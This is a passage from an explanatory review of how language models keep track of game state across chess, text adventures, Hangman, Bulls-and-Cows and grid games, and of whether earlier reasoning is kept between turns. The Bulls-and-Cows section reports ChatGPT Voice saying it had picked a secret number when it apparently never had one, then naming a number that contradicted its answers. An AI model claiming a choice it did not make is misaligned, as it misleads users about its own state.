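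Pricope's own benchmark reverses the task by giving the final position and asking for the moves that must have led to it, such as a legal game of exactly 45 half-moves. GPT-6 Astra at high effort failed 22 of 24 attempts without tools. Pricope chose most of the 12 problems because the model had failed on them before, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how it does on such problems in general. The task also depends heavily on search. In one attempt at the 45-half-move problem, using code, the model found a legal game of 47 half-moves and concluded that a shorter one was impossible because a pawn on g6 would block a bishop. The model had followed that sequence of moves correctly but hadn't considered the order in the reference solution, where the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn gets there.

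## Text adventures, video games and dialogue games played to the end

Text adventures show the player part of the game's state, whereas a chess tester can show the whole board or hide all of it. The player types commands such as "go north" or "take lamp", and the game describes only the room the player is in. The player has to keep track of what the other rooms contain, which doors they have unlocked and where they left things.

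*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 25 Infocom text adventures from the 1980s, including *Zork I* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. A game can take a person more than 30 hours and requires hundreds of precise commands. At each step, the model received the complete history of the session, which could grow beyond 100,000 tokens, and replied with a short explanation and one command. It had no notepad, map or other outside tools. Each run lasted up to 500 steps.

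The software kept the short explanations in the history but deleted any longer thinking after each turn, so a thinking model had only a brief record of its earlier plans. Non-thinking models wrote the same kind of explanation before each command, so they could also reason a little in writing.

Models could return to any earlier point in the game with a "restore" command. This makes the game's state harder to track, because undone events stay in the history. If a player picks up a lamp at step 150 and then restores step 120, the lamp is back where it was. The feature still helped, making a difference after 500 steps of more than 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 6% for Grok 3 Mini.

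The score for each game is the largest share of its checkpoints that the model reached at any time. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 37.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 33.9%. No model finished a game. When the prompt included Infocom's official hint booklets, GPT-5 reached 70.0% and finished five games. Another 300 steps added only 3.4 points without the hints and 4.7 points with them.

Newer models probably exceed these 2025 scores. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, describes a homemade adventure with ten rooms, three keys and a room that rotates when the player turns a crank next door. An agent built around Claude Opus 5 was the first to solve it. The rotating room tests tracking well because its state changes out of the player's sight. But this is one small game, and the software around the model may have contributed to the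 result.

### A matchbook and a cliff

Phan and colleagues describe two memory failures in detail, including one in *Zork I* where models dropped a matchbook in the Atlantis Room but later "remembered" leaving it in the Studio. To find it, a model only has to look up the last command that moved the matchbook and the room where it gave that command. The mistake is therefore closer to a failure of recall than to an error in a long chain of updates.

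In *Wishbringer*, most models had trouble getting back down a cliff they had climbed. Retracing their steps meant reversing both the order and the directions. If the way up had been north, up, east, the way down would be west, down, south. The game describes the current location, so the model doesn't have to work out where it is, but it must find the right stretch of the history and turn it into a route. Phan and colleagues see the failure as a sign that the models have difficulty building and using a mental map.

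In both cases, the necessary information was still in the input. The models also walked in circles, acted as if they had picked up items they hadn't, and repeated old actions more often as the history grew. About two thirds of the models in the study were thinking models, so thinking probably did not prevent the cliff failure in many of them.

### More tokens and more progress

Models that wrote more tokens generally got further, although the benefit shrank beyond a certain amount. Phan and colleagues point out that many steps, such as walking through a familiar room, need little thought. No model finished a game without hints, so each played 12,500 steps across the 25 games. A model's average output per step is therefore its total output divided by 12,500.

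| Model | Output tokens per step, no hints | Progress, no hints | Progress, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 800 | 30.9% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 264 | 24.7% | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 248 | 26.4% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 216 | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 22.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56 | 10.6% | 15.9% |

The table also shows why comparing different models can't isolate the effect of thinking. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the same amount, but the larger model made about twice as much progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote almost four times as much as GPT-4.1 and led it by only 0.4 points without hints, but by 23 points with them. This might mean that thinking helps a model apply hints to its current situation, but the two models also differ in other ways.

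In another pair, though, the thinking model did worse. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 12.8% without hints, 10 points below the non-thinking GPT-4.1. Because o4-mini is also a smaller model, this gap doesn't show that thinking hurts. Phan and colleagues ran every thinking model at high effort, so they did not compare one model at two settings.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

*The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, October 2025) makes that comparison in three two-player games. Copies of the same model played both sides, in English, German and Italian.

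In Deal or No Deal, the players divide a set of items, such as a book, two hats and two balls, that are worth different amounts to each of them. They talk for up to five turns and then make secret proposals. If they claim more items than there are, both get nothing. In Air Balloon Survival, they must agree on which of 15 or 35 items to keep on a sinking balloon, based on each item's weight and their own private values.

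Clean Up tests tracking more than the other two games, where the items and their values never change and the players mainly have to remember offers and work out each other's preferences. In Clean Up, each player has a grid of 49 squares with three to seven objects and can't see the other player's grid. They take turns to send a message or move an object, and try to make the two grids identical. In the sample game, a player learns that the other has moved an object but not which one, so the players have to follow each other's grids from what they say.

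The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are averages over the three languages, first with reasoning off and then with it on.

| Model | Deal or No Deal | Clean Up | Air Balloon Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 → 84 | 71 → 96 | 83 → 98 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25 → 79 | 74 → 96 | 85 → 97 |
| Claude 4 | 78 → 86 | 83 → 90 | 27 → 83 |
| Qwen-3 | 18 → 59 | 32 → 86 | 7 → 81 |

Reasoning helped all four models in all three games, which is good evidence that its benefits extend beyond static problems. The evidence that it helped the models track state is weaker. No model's largest gain was in Clean Up, where players change the state by moving objects. GPT-5 gained most in Deal or No Deal, while Claude 4 gained 56 points in Air Balloon Survival and only 8 in each of the other two games. Air Balloon Survival involves choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, a well-known mathematical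 problem, so Claude 4's gain there may come mostly from better calculation.

The score also combines the quality of the result with the share of games that the models completed properly. A model that breaks the format too often loses points even if it tracks the game state correctly. Deal or No Deal allows no second attempt after such a mistake, so some of the large gains there may come from following the rules more carefully.

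Hakimov and colleagues also tested two weaker pairs. With reasoning, Nemotron-Nano-9B's average score rose from 10.8 to 15.2, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 35.7 to 15.1. However, Llama's reasoning version is a separate model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. About a third of its traces repeated the same thought or action at least three times, and one sample trace switched between eight languages. The extra training may have damaged the model, so the drop is weak evidence against reasoning. Qwen-3 also used separate versions for the two modes, so its average gain of 56 points is harder to interpret than the gains of GPT-5 and Claude.

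GPT-5's average rose from 61.1 to 92.5, at almost four times the cost. GPT-5-mini with reasoning came within two points of that score and was the most cost-efficient commercial model.

The gains appeared in every language. GPT-5 gained 37 points in German, 33 in English and 25 in Italian. The open models mostly reasoned in English, whatever the language of the game. Only 6% of their reasoning messages were in German when they played in German, and 3% in Italian when they played in Italian, compared with 84% in both cases for Claude 4. Qwen-3 still gained 58 points in German, so a model can apparently follow a conversation in one language while reasoning in another.

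Hakimov and colleagues conclude that reasoning allows models to adapt their strategy during a game. They look for signs of this partly in the wording of traces from the first turn, when the players have had little to adapt to. The scores are better evidence that reasoning helps, but they don't show whether it helps by changing the plan during the game or by producing a better plan at the start.

### Games that no model has seen before

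Infocom's games are about 40 years old, so models may have read about them in training. In *AgentOdyssey*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by having a language model generate new games with their own places, objects, recipes and rules. They question models about each game's world before play and drop any game the models already seem to know.

At every step, the game shows the time, the player's condition, what the player is holding, what is in the current area and which areas are next to it. The player has to remember everything else. In one run, the agent dropped a wooden dagger at step 89 and picked it up again at step 169. The game also hides some rules, such as one that makes enemies stronger between midnight and 1 a.m.

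The researchers varied how much recent history GPT-5 could see in *Remnant*, a game whose main quest has 24 stages. After each run of 500 steps, they asked multiple-choice questions about the game's world and the agent's own past actions.

| Recent steps in the input | Stages completed | Correct about the game world | Correct about its own past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32% | 21% |
| 1 | 0 | 37% | 37% |
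| 5 | 1 | 41% | 59% |
| 10 | 1 | 43% | 37% |
| 20 | 1 | 50% | 38% |
| All | 3 | 71% | 92% |

The full history gave the best results on all three measures. A human player completed nine stages. The scores for questions about the past don't rise steadily, perhaps because each run produced its own questions. Most results come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

Short-term memory also helped some agents that already had another kind of memory. One agent stored its experiences in a database and retrieved a few relevant ones at each step. With GPT-5, it completed one stage without the most recent steps in its input and two with them. Its smaller achievements, such as exploring areas and making objects, rose from 4 to 15. Zhang and colleagues give the example of collecting five logs, where the agent has to remember both the goal and how many logs it has so far. With GPT-5-mini,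 the agent completed one stage with or without the recent steps, and adding them reduced its smaller achievements from 10 to 6, although Zhang and colleagues describe the benefit as consistent.

Over six games, GPT-5 completed 47.7% of the main quest on average with the full history, 30.0% with the database and recent steps, and 24.1% with recent steps alone. But the agent with the full history used about 52,000 tokens per step in the five games other than *Remnant*, compared with roughly 2,500 to 3,400 for the other agents.

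### Extra reflection and summaries

The same study tested adding a step in which the agent reflected on its experience, and another in which it summarised the history. Each reduced the number of completed stages in *Remnant*, from three to two with GPT-5 and the full history, and from two to one with GPT-5-mini. Zhang and colleagues suggest that thinking models already review and summarise their experience as they reason, so a separate step adds nothing.

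Reflection may also have failed because it used up the context window. It raised GPT-5's average use from about 52,000 tokens per step to 125,000, and the researchers note that the agent stopped running when the window was full. The summaries cut the average to 37,000 tokens. With them, GPT-5 still answered 92% of the questions about its past correctly, and it completed 19 smaller achievements, up from 13. Neither addition clearly helped with the main quest, but a difference of one stage in a single run can't establish that they did harm.

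Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025) found similarly mixed effects in an older study, *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks*. At every step, they gave models the current state, the full history of the episode and a list of possible actions. They then added a reflection step, sometimes followed by a planner that looked up to three moves ahead. One game involved choosing between two slot machines, and playing it well only requires a simple count of past rewards. In this game, the median score of the thinking model DeepSeek-R1-14B fell from 41.0 to 34.6 with reflection, and to 32.1 with reflection and the planner.

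However, DeepSeek-R1-14B's median improved from 0.4 to 1.0 with both additions in a game about delivering a message while avoiding an enemy. Reflection also hurt a non-thinking model. In a three-disk Tower of Hanoi, it reduced the median number of disks that Llama 3.3 70B moved to the goal from two to one. The study had only three runs per condition, and results differed widely between runs, so it is weak support for the idea that thinking makes separate reflection unnecessary.

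Neither study switched a model's thinking mode off, so their results measure what more reflection adds to a model's existing way of reasoning, not the value of thinking itself.

### Notes, maps and programs

In other game tests, outside tools do part of the tracking. The best-known examples are the 2025 demonstrations in which Claude and Gemini played Pokémon. Phan and colleagues note that such runs often relied on automatic summaries of the history, path-finding tools and external notepads. A path-finding tool would have solved the cliff problem in *Wishbringer*, and a notepad could have recorded where the matchbook was. The result of a Pokémon run with these aids reflects the whole system, so it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the model. Experiments that remove only the earlier reasoning from a video game's history can give better evidence of what that reasoning contributes.

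Models that are allowed to take notes do not always use them well. In a 2026 benchmark, the research group Epoch AI had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times in a row. It gave them the rulebook, a card database and a map, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 games, and all stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21. None of the agents in AgentOdyssey learned to write down recipes for later use, although the game let them.

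The card game also tests whether a longer history helps. When a conversation reaches 250,000 tokens, the software compacts it, and the model can then keep specific information only through its notes. According to Epoch AI, only the Claude Fable models benefited significantly from a higher limit. In AgentOdyssey, the full history had an advantage over alternatives that used only a few thousand tokens per step. The two results are compatible, because a model may gain a lot from its first tens of thousands of tokens of history and little from going beyond 250,000.

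At the other extreme, a program can track the state for the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 100% on the public demo games for Tycho, a system by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati. Tycho keeps one growing conversation per game. It can also have a separate builder write a program that simulates the game, and test that program for errors before using it to plan. The program then keeps the state, as with the programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so the score doesn't show how well the model could track the games in its own text. Developers can also adjust a system to the demo games because those games are public.

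Two other collections of games show at least part of the state on every turn. BALROG, by Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, ranges from small grid worlds to the dungeon game NetHack, which can take thousands of steps. At each step, the model receives a new observation and a description of the valid actions, according to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page. The leaderboard reports the average percentage of the games that a model completes, which depends on both reading the current scene and remembering earlier ones.

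*Lmgame Bench* uses Super Mario Bros, Sokoban, 2048, Candy Crush, Tetris and the courtroom game Ace Attorney. In Sokoban and 2048, the current board contains everything the player needs to choose a move, so these games test planning more than keeping track of state. Ace Attorney depends more on remembering what witnesses said. Developers can replace the benchmark's standard agent with their own, which may add memory or tools, so a difference between two entries may not come from the models.

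### What a game score shows about tracking

Hint booklets in TextQuests nearly doubled o3's progress, even though its longest input grew from about 82,000 tokens to 90,000. Much of what o3 missed without hints was therefore probably due to not knowing how to solve the puzzles, rather than losing track of the game's state. The hints may also have made tracking easier by reducing how much the model wandered, so the whole 30-point gain can't be attributed to puzzle-solving.

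An agent can also remember what has happened in a game and still make little progress. With the full history, GPT-5 answered 92% of the questions about its own past in *Remnant* but completed only 3 of the 24 stages. According to Zhang and colleagues, agents ignored objects they would need later, lost sight of the main goal after finishing a smaller one, and repeated actions the game had already rejected.

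The reverse happened in a simpler game, *Mark*. Qwen3-4B, with recent steps in its input and extra training on its own experience during the game, completed 7 of 17 stages but answered only 5% of the questions about its past correctly. Anyone measuring only its progress would have missed this problem. The researchers suspect that the training damaged its general language ability, so it may have retained more than it could express.

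Models can make some progress in a game without memory. GPT-5-mini completed one stage of *Remnant* with no record of earlier steps, and GPT-5 also completed one stage with a record of the last 20 steps. A test of state tracking therefore needs stages that a player can't pass without memory.

High scores are more informative when the game is new and much of its state is hidden. GPT-5 finished all 17 stages of *Mark* in 192 steps with the full history, but completed only 11 stages in the maximum 500 steps when it could see only the most recent steps. The model and the game were the same, so the longer history helped, but it is unclear whether GPT-5 used it to track the state, learn the rules or remember its goals. GPT-5 was also not run with thinking turned off.

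## Whether earlier reasoning is kept between moves

Deleting a model's reasoning after every turn, as the TextQuests software did, can also cause failures in much simpler games. On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 to think of a secret word for Hangman. The summary of its reasoning showed that it had picked "GALAXY", and it drew six blanks. When they asked whether the word contained an A, Gemini produced new reasoning in which the word was "JUNGLE" and replied that there was no A.

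Each reasoning trace made sense on its own. On the second turn, the model's input apparently included the rules and the six blanks but not the trace in which it had chosen a word, so it chose another word that fit the blanks.

A trace can serve as memory only if the model can read it on later turns. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) examine where else a chat system might store a choice the model has made. The model's weights are the same for every user and don't change during a conversation. The software also stores internal numbers for the text it has processed, but it computes them from that text, so they contain no record of a word the model "decided on" without writing it down. When the software removes a trace, the model processes the conversation as if the trace never existed.

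### What providers keep in late 2026

In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide still described a conversation in which the visible messages carry over from step to step but the reasoning does not. The table lists the current defaults for OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming interfaces, taken from their documentation. The companies' chat apps may work differently.

| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns, by default |
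|---|---|
| OpenAI models released before GPT-5.6 | Left out |
| GPT-5.6 family | Included |
| Claude Opus before 4.5, Sonnet before 4.6, Haiku up to 4.5 | Left out |
| Claude Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Included |

GPT-6.1 Sol can also include earlier reasoning, and each response from OpenAI's interface shows which setting was used. Developers can change the default on many models from both companies.

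Even when earlier reasoning is included by default, the tester's software has to supply it. OpenAI treats each request as independent, so the software must either link the request to the previous response or send back everything the model produced, including the reasoning in encrypted form. A chess program that saves and sends back only the visible moves will lose the reasoning, even with GPT-5.6.

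With older models, sending the reasoning back may have no effect. In a forum thread, *Responses API Context Management*, a developer quotes OpenAI guidance that the model does not see reasoning from older turns even if developers send it. Another developer, jumploops, noticed that the free share of the context window rose after each user message, for example from 70% to 85%, and found that the system had removed the old reasoning.

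Switching models mid-game can also lose earlier reasoning. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within the same family. Claude Fable 5.1 can read traces from Claude Opus 5.5, but not the other way round. This could have affected Fugu's blindfold chess games.

According to the hosting company Fireworks AI, some open models drop their earlier reasoning whenever the user sends a new message, while others keep it. The company also says that a model works most reliably when its history is handled as it was in training. A tester who keeps or removes reasoning differently than in training is therefore also giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

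OpenAI's *Model guidance* says that keeping earlier reasoning improves quality over many turns, and Anthropic says that it does not harm performance. Neither company gives figures for its claim, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Why a secret word needs a private record

Hangman is a useful test because the secret word can't be worked out from the conversation. Suppose the board shows "_ a t", the words "cat" and "hat" are both still possible, and the player guesses C. The correct reply depends on which of the two is the secret word.

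The difficulty is the same as with the hidden coin, and Baldelli and colleagues prove it formally. The model draws its reply from a probability distribution π(reply | H, x), where H is the conversation so far and x is the new guess. This distribution has no term for the secret word. If two words fit every earlier reply but require different answers to x, the model has the same probability of saying yes whichever word is the secret. To be right every time, it would have to always say yes for one word and always say no for the other. Randomness doesn't help, because choosing yes or no with equal probability would still be wrong half the time. The model could solve the problem by writing the word in the conversation, but then the word would no longer be secret.

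The proof applies to models of any size and however long they reason before a reply, provided that the reasoning then disappears.

The proof also concerns a word fixed at the start. A host with no word in mind can avoid contradicting itself by giving only replies that leave at least one word possible. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated such a host in Bulls-and-Cows, a number-guessing game. It answered as if the secret were a random number that still fitted the conversation. A simulated guesser needed 5.92 guesses on average against this host, the same as against an honest one. Playing a game to the end therefore can't show whether the host had a secret all along.

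### Forking the game after four turns

Baldelli and colleagues got around this by copying the game. A scripted player started a game of Hangman and guessed letters. After four turns, the software split the conversation into branches. In one, it prompted the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, it presented one candidate word and allowed only a yes or no answer. The five candidates included the revealed word, and all fitted the letters so far. The model passed if it answered yes to the revealed word and no to the other four, unless it had given the word away during the game.

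A model that flipped a coin in every branch would pass about 3% of the time (½ to the fifth power).

In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden disease and answered a medical student's questions about symptoms. The study tested four open reasoning models and ran 50 games for each combination of model, task and type of memory. In every condition, the models could reason before each reply. In the table, "discarded" means the software deleted the trace after each turn, "kept" means all traces stayed in the input, and "note" means the model had a short private text, rewritten after every turn.

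| Model | Hangman: discarded | Hangman: kept | Hangman: note | Diagnosis: discarded | Diagnosis: kept | Diagnosis: note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% | 14% | 82% | 56% |

In Hangman, keeping the traces raised the pass rate from at most 12% to at least 82%. This is unusually clean evidence about memory, because the models wrote traces in both conditions and the only difference was whether earlier ones were kept. Reasoning afresh on every turn was almost useless because the models could not recover an earlier choice without a record of it.

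Without memory, the models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B usually answered no to every candidate, including the word it revealed in the other branch. GPT-OSS 120B often answered yes to several words in Hangman but tended to answer no to every disease in the diagnosis task.

Baldelli and colleagues reran three conditions with GPT-OSS 120B in Hangman, forking after two, four, six or eight turns. With traces kept, the model passed at least 94% of the time at every fork, compared with 82% at the four-turn fork in the main experiment. A difference of 10 or 15 points between keeping traces and using a note may therefore be noise. The gap between keeping traces and having no memory is much larger, since the model without memory passed only 8% to 18% of the time in the rerun.

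The diagnosis results are weaker and less consistent. Qwen3 32B barely improved with any kind of memory, largely because it tended to name the secret disease in the open conversation. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model too helpful and transparent, but they did not test this.

GPT-OSS 120B passed 26% of diagnosis games with no memory, perhaps partly because it tended to pick the same disease. It strongly favored sarcoidosis when asked to reveal its disease, and a model that picks the same disease every time may seem to remember it. The same tendency helped little in Hangman, where the model favored the word "planet" even more strongly but passed only 12% of games.

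### A short note in place of the traces

Keeping reasoning traces uses many tokens, most of which are of no further use. Baldelli and colleagues found that kept traces took up about ten times as much of the input as the private notes or the other kinds of memory they tested. The notes usually stayed under 100 tokens.

In the note condition, the software called the model a second time after each reply. The model received the old note, the recent conversation and the trace from the current turn, and then updated the note. It could therefore copy the secret from the trace into the note before the trace was discarded. One note from a Hangman game listed the word "puzzle", three remaining lives and the guessed letters S, R and A.

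The results were much worse when the model had to decide whether to update the note than when the software updated it every turn. Qwen3 32B passed 12% of Hangman games when it decided, compared with 92% when the software did the updating. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 72% and 98%. A model with a notepad may still lose track of the game because it doesn't write down the right information in time.

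Four existing memory systems for language models did no better in Hangman than having no memory, with pass rates of 0% to 14%. They store and retrieve facts from the conversation, which never included the secret word. In one example, a system called Mem0 had recorded that the player wanted to guess the letter H and had six lives, but not the word. In the diagnosis task, however, Mem0 reached 50% with GPT-OSS 120B, almost as high as with kept traces. Baldelli and colleagues still describe these systems as no better than the plain model. The high score could be luck, since that task had 16 combinations of system and model.

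The test only checked whether the model kept the same word or disease. The guessed letters and remaining lives changed every turn, but they didn't count toward the pass rate. The results show that a short note can preserve a fixed choice, but they don't show whether a model can keep a note accurate when the state changes, as a chess position does over 50 moves.

### Bulls-and-Cows by voice

Kocakir and Ugurdag studied a consumer product, ChatGPT Voice, using a version of Bulls-and-Cows. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits, and the player tries to guess it. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 has four digits in the right place. There are 27,216 possible numbers, so after each answer a computer can list those that still fit. If none are left,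 the host has contradicted itself.

In five games played in Turkish on 26 November 2026, a laptop read out guesses to ChatGPT, always choosing a number that fitted everything ChatGPT had said so far. ChatGPT said at the start of each game that it had picked a number, but it contradicted itself in all five, on turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6. Until then, its answers narrowed down the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would. In the fourth game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the laptop guessed it, ChatGPT replied that just two digits were in the right place.

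At the end of each game, the laptop sent a message giving up and asking for the number. In four of the games, ChatGPT named a number that contradicted most of its earlier answers, and in one of those it contradicted all eight. In the remaining game, ChatGPT replied that it had forgotten the number.

The researchers conclude that the host probably never had a number. A host that had one but scored guesses badly could also contradict itself, and language models are prone to errors when comparing digits. But if the host had held the number it named in the first game, it would have scored all eight guesses wrongly. A fork test could help separate the two explanations, but the study did not include one. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT Voice reasons before it replies or keeps any reasoning between turns. The five games, all on one account, show that the failure still occurs, but not how often.

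In the study's simulations, small lapses added up quickly. A host that ignored the conversation and gave plausible answers contradicted itself by turn 5 in 79% of games. A host that took the conversation into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself by then in 12% of games. ChatGPT's five games best fitted a host that took the conversation into account on about 30% of turns, though anything up to 60% was plausible.

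Kocakir and Ugurdag propose storing the number on a server and having ordinary code score the guesses. The server would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the number at the start, so the player could check at the end that it had not changed. This would make the game fair, but the model would no longer track anything, so the game could not test whether it can. Using programs to solve the Tower of Hanoi has the same limitation.

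### Unfamiliar video games with and without reasoning

Keeping reasoning traces between moves can preserve a secret, as in Hangman. It could also help in games without secrets by preserving what a model has worked out. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from the Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek families on small grid games originally used in a brain-imaging study. There are twelve versions of seven games, with nine levels per version, for a total of 108 levels.

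On every step, the model received a text description of the screen with the colour and position of each object, the score and the player's inventory. Objects had names that did not reveal their function, so a key might be called "ORANGE". The model had to discover which object it controlled, what the others did and how to win. It could always see the full history of screens and its own moves. It had to win twice in a row to reach the next level.

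In the "copied-reasoning" condition, the model thought before each move, and the software copied its reasoning into the conversation, where the model could read it on all later turns. In the "action-only" condition, thinking was off and the history contained no reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65% of the levels in the copied-reasoning condition and 18% in the action-only condition. Qwen3.5-397B solved 55% and 19%, respectively. Human players solved 75%.

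In one game, DeepSeek V3.2 began with a trace of more than 12,000 characters, much of it about which object on the screen it controlled. When it moved up and the dark blue object moved up too, it concluded that this object was the player. Later, after touching a gold object and dying, it inferred that gold might be dangerous. If the traces stay in the input, the model can read these conclusions. Otherwise it has to work them out again from the record of screens and moves.

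However, the conditions differ in two ways. In copied-reasoning mode, the model reasons about the current move and can also read its reasoning about earlier ones. In action-only mode, it can do neither. The comparison lacks a third condition, in which the model reasons before each move and the software then discards the trace. Comparing that condition with action-only would show the value of reasoning about the current move, and comparing it with copied reasoning would show the value of keeping earlier reasoning. Without it, it is unclear how much of DeepSeek V3.2's 47-point gain comes from each.

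Part of the improvement probably comes from thinking about the current move. Thinking models did better on the running-total task even though the software removed their earlier reasoning. In these video games, the screen shows the current position of every object, so a model could plan a route without remembering its earlier reasoning. The study is therefore better evidence about learning rules and planning than about tracking state.

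The rule for advancing may also exaggerate the gap, because a modest difference in skill early in a game can become a large difference in levels solved. A model that can't win twice in a row on the second level never reaches the other seven, which all count as unsolved.

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, doesn't fit the overall pattern, although Botos and colleagues describe the loss from removing reasoning as uniform across models. It solved 12 of the 108 levels (11%) with copied reasoning and at least 13% without reasoning, since the eight models' scores without reasoning ranged from 13% to 31%. The difference could be as small as two levels, too few to show that reasoning hurt this model, but there is no sign that it helped. A small model may draw poor conclusions and then reread them on every later turn, though the study doesn't test this.

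### When old reasoning should help or harm

The case for keeping traces or a note is clearest for private information, because the model can't recover it from the rest of the input. The case is also strong when a conclusion took many steps to reach, such as a chess position worked out from the moves or a rule learned by losing a life. The model could reach it again, but it would use more tokens and risk new mistakes on every turn. When the tester shows the full state each turn, old traces are less useful, though they may still contain a useful plan.

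Keeping earlier reasoning also makes a wrong conclusion more dangerous. If a model is mistaken about which square its bishop is on at move 20 and the trace stays in the input, it may build on that mistake for the rest of the game. Without the trace, it would have to look at the moves again. A mistake left in the input can also cause new errors through self-conditioning, even when the model doesn't reuse the wrong result.

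There is little direct evidence that keeping earlier reasoning causes this harm. Sinha and colleagues saw self-conditioning in Gemma3 models whose earlier reasoning was kept, but not in thinking Qwen3 models whose earlier reasoning was not kept. Differences in training could also explain this result. In Hangman, most of the models that kept their reasoning traces passed nearly every game, but those traces contained a secret word, which can't be wrong in the way a chess position can.

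Botos and colleagues found a milder problem in the video games. After winning a level, some models repeated the same route on the next attempt, even when they had described a shorter one in their reasoning. Models took a median of 45 to 88 steps to win a level again, depending on the model, compared with 32 for people. This repetition was less common in larger Qwen3.5 models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models. The reasoning traces may not be the cause, because the history also included the winning moves.

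OpenAI advises developers to include earlier reasoning when a task's goals, assumptions and priorities stay stable, and to leave it out when it is no longer relevant. By that standard, a long plan for a chess attack is worth keeping while the attack is still possible, but may distract the model after the opponent trades queens.

Length puts a practical limit on keeping earlier reasoning. The answers that Liu and colleagues collected from thinking models in chess averaged about 5,000 tokens. If a model kept that much text from every turn, it would have about 230,000 tokens of old reasoning in its input by turn 47, the average length of their hidden-board conversations. A written board, updated every turn, would preserve the position in about 100 tokens. However, it would leave out the reasons behind the moves, and any mistake in it would carry over just as a mistake in a trace would.

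Researchers could measure the harm by planting a known error in a kept trace and counting the mistakes that follow. They can do this with open models, but not with Claude, whose traces are encrypted and must be sent back unaltered. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* page says that new accounts can also no longer edit the messages around a trace on Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models, and that no account can edit them on Claude Fable 5.2. The company introduced the rule to stop others from training models on Claude's reasoning. Developers may still leave out all the traces from earlier turns in a conversation without tools, so researchers could still test the condition missing from "Reason to Play" on these models.

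## Whether longer reasoning causes failure or only accompanies it

Hard problems tend to draw long reasoning traces and also produce more wrong answers. Long traces can therefore go together with failure even when the extra reasoning helps. Suppose a model chooses moves in 100 easy and 100 hard chess positions, with these results:

| Positions | Good moves after short traces | Good moves after long traces |
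|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 of 90 (90%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Hard | 4 of 10 (40%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| All | 85 of 100 (85%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

Among positions of similar difficulty, long traces scored 10 points higher than short ones. They scored 30 points lower overall because most of them came from hard positions.

Real data show the same raw pattern. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's wrong answers tended to have longer traces than its right ones on three sets of problems. On the mathematics set MATH-500, traces also grew longer as the problems got harder. But *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that trace length followed difficulty only somewhat on problems close to the training data, and was unrelated to it on problems with a different structure. Length may therefore also be unrelated to difficulty in an unfamiliar game.

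Comparing several attempts at the same question holds difficulty constant. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) did this and still found that shorter traces were more often right. But errors may cause the extra length, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more while trying to recover. The share of failed steps in a trace predicted errors better than its length did. The traces in *The Illusion of Thinking* fit this explanation, since on puzzles that were too hard for it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often settled on a wrong solution early and wasted the rest of its tokens. The "doom loops" that Rawat and colleagues saw may also result from getting stuck rather than cause it.

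### Setting the length from outside

To find out whether longer reasoning causes failure, a tester has to vary the reasoning length while keeping the question the same. The simplest way is to run each question with thinking on and off. Another is to run the same model with several token budgets or effort levels.

*S1Arena-MM* (2026) used an especially well-controlled version of the budget method. Each model wrote one trace of up to 2,048 tokens per question without knowing its budget, and the researchers cut that trace at different points, so the budgets differed only in where the text stopped. The method can't show what happens beyond the cap, which up to 92% of traces reached in tasks where each decision affected the next. For several models, accuracy without reasoning also depended on how the reasoning was removed. They were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with an empty trace than with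 thinking switched off.

A limit on thinking tokens has no effect if the model never reaches it. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a limit of either 32,000 or 4,000 thinking tokens per request. It wrote a median of 420 tokens per turn with the higher limit and 387 with the lower one. The researchers treated the two sets of runs as samples of the same condition.

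Testers can also force a model to keep reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) blocked the marker that ends the trace and added the word "Wait" until the trace reached a minimum length, which ranged from 256 to 16,384 tokens. Accuracy fell as the minimum rose. The extra text did cause errors in this experiment, but the model was being made to reconsider an answer it had already finished, which is different from letting it reason longer about a hard problem.

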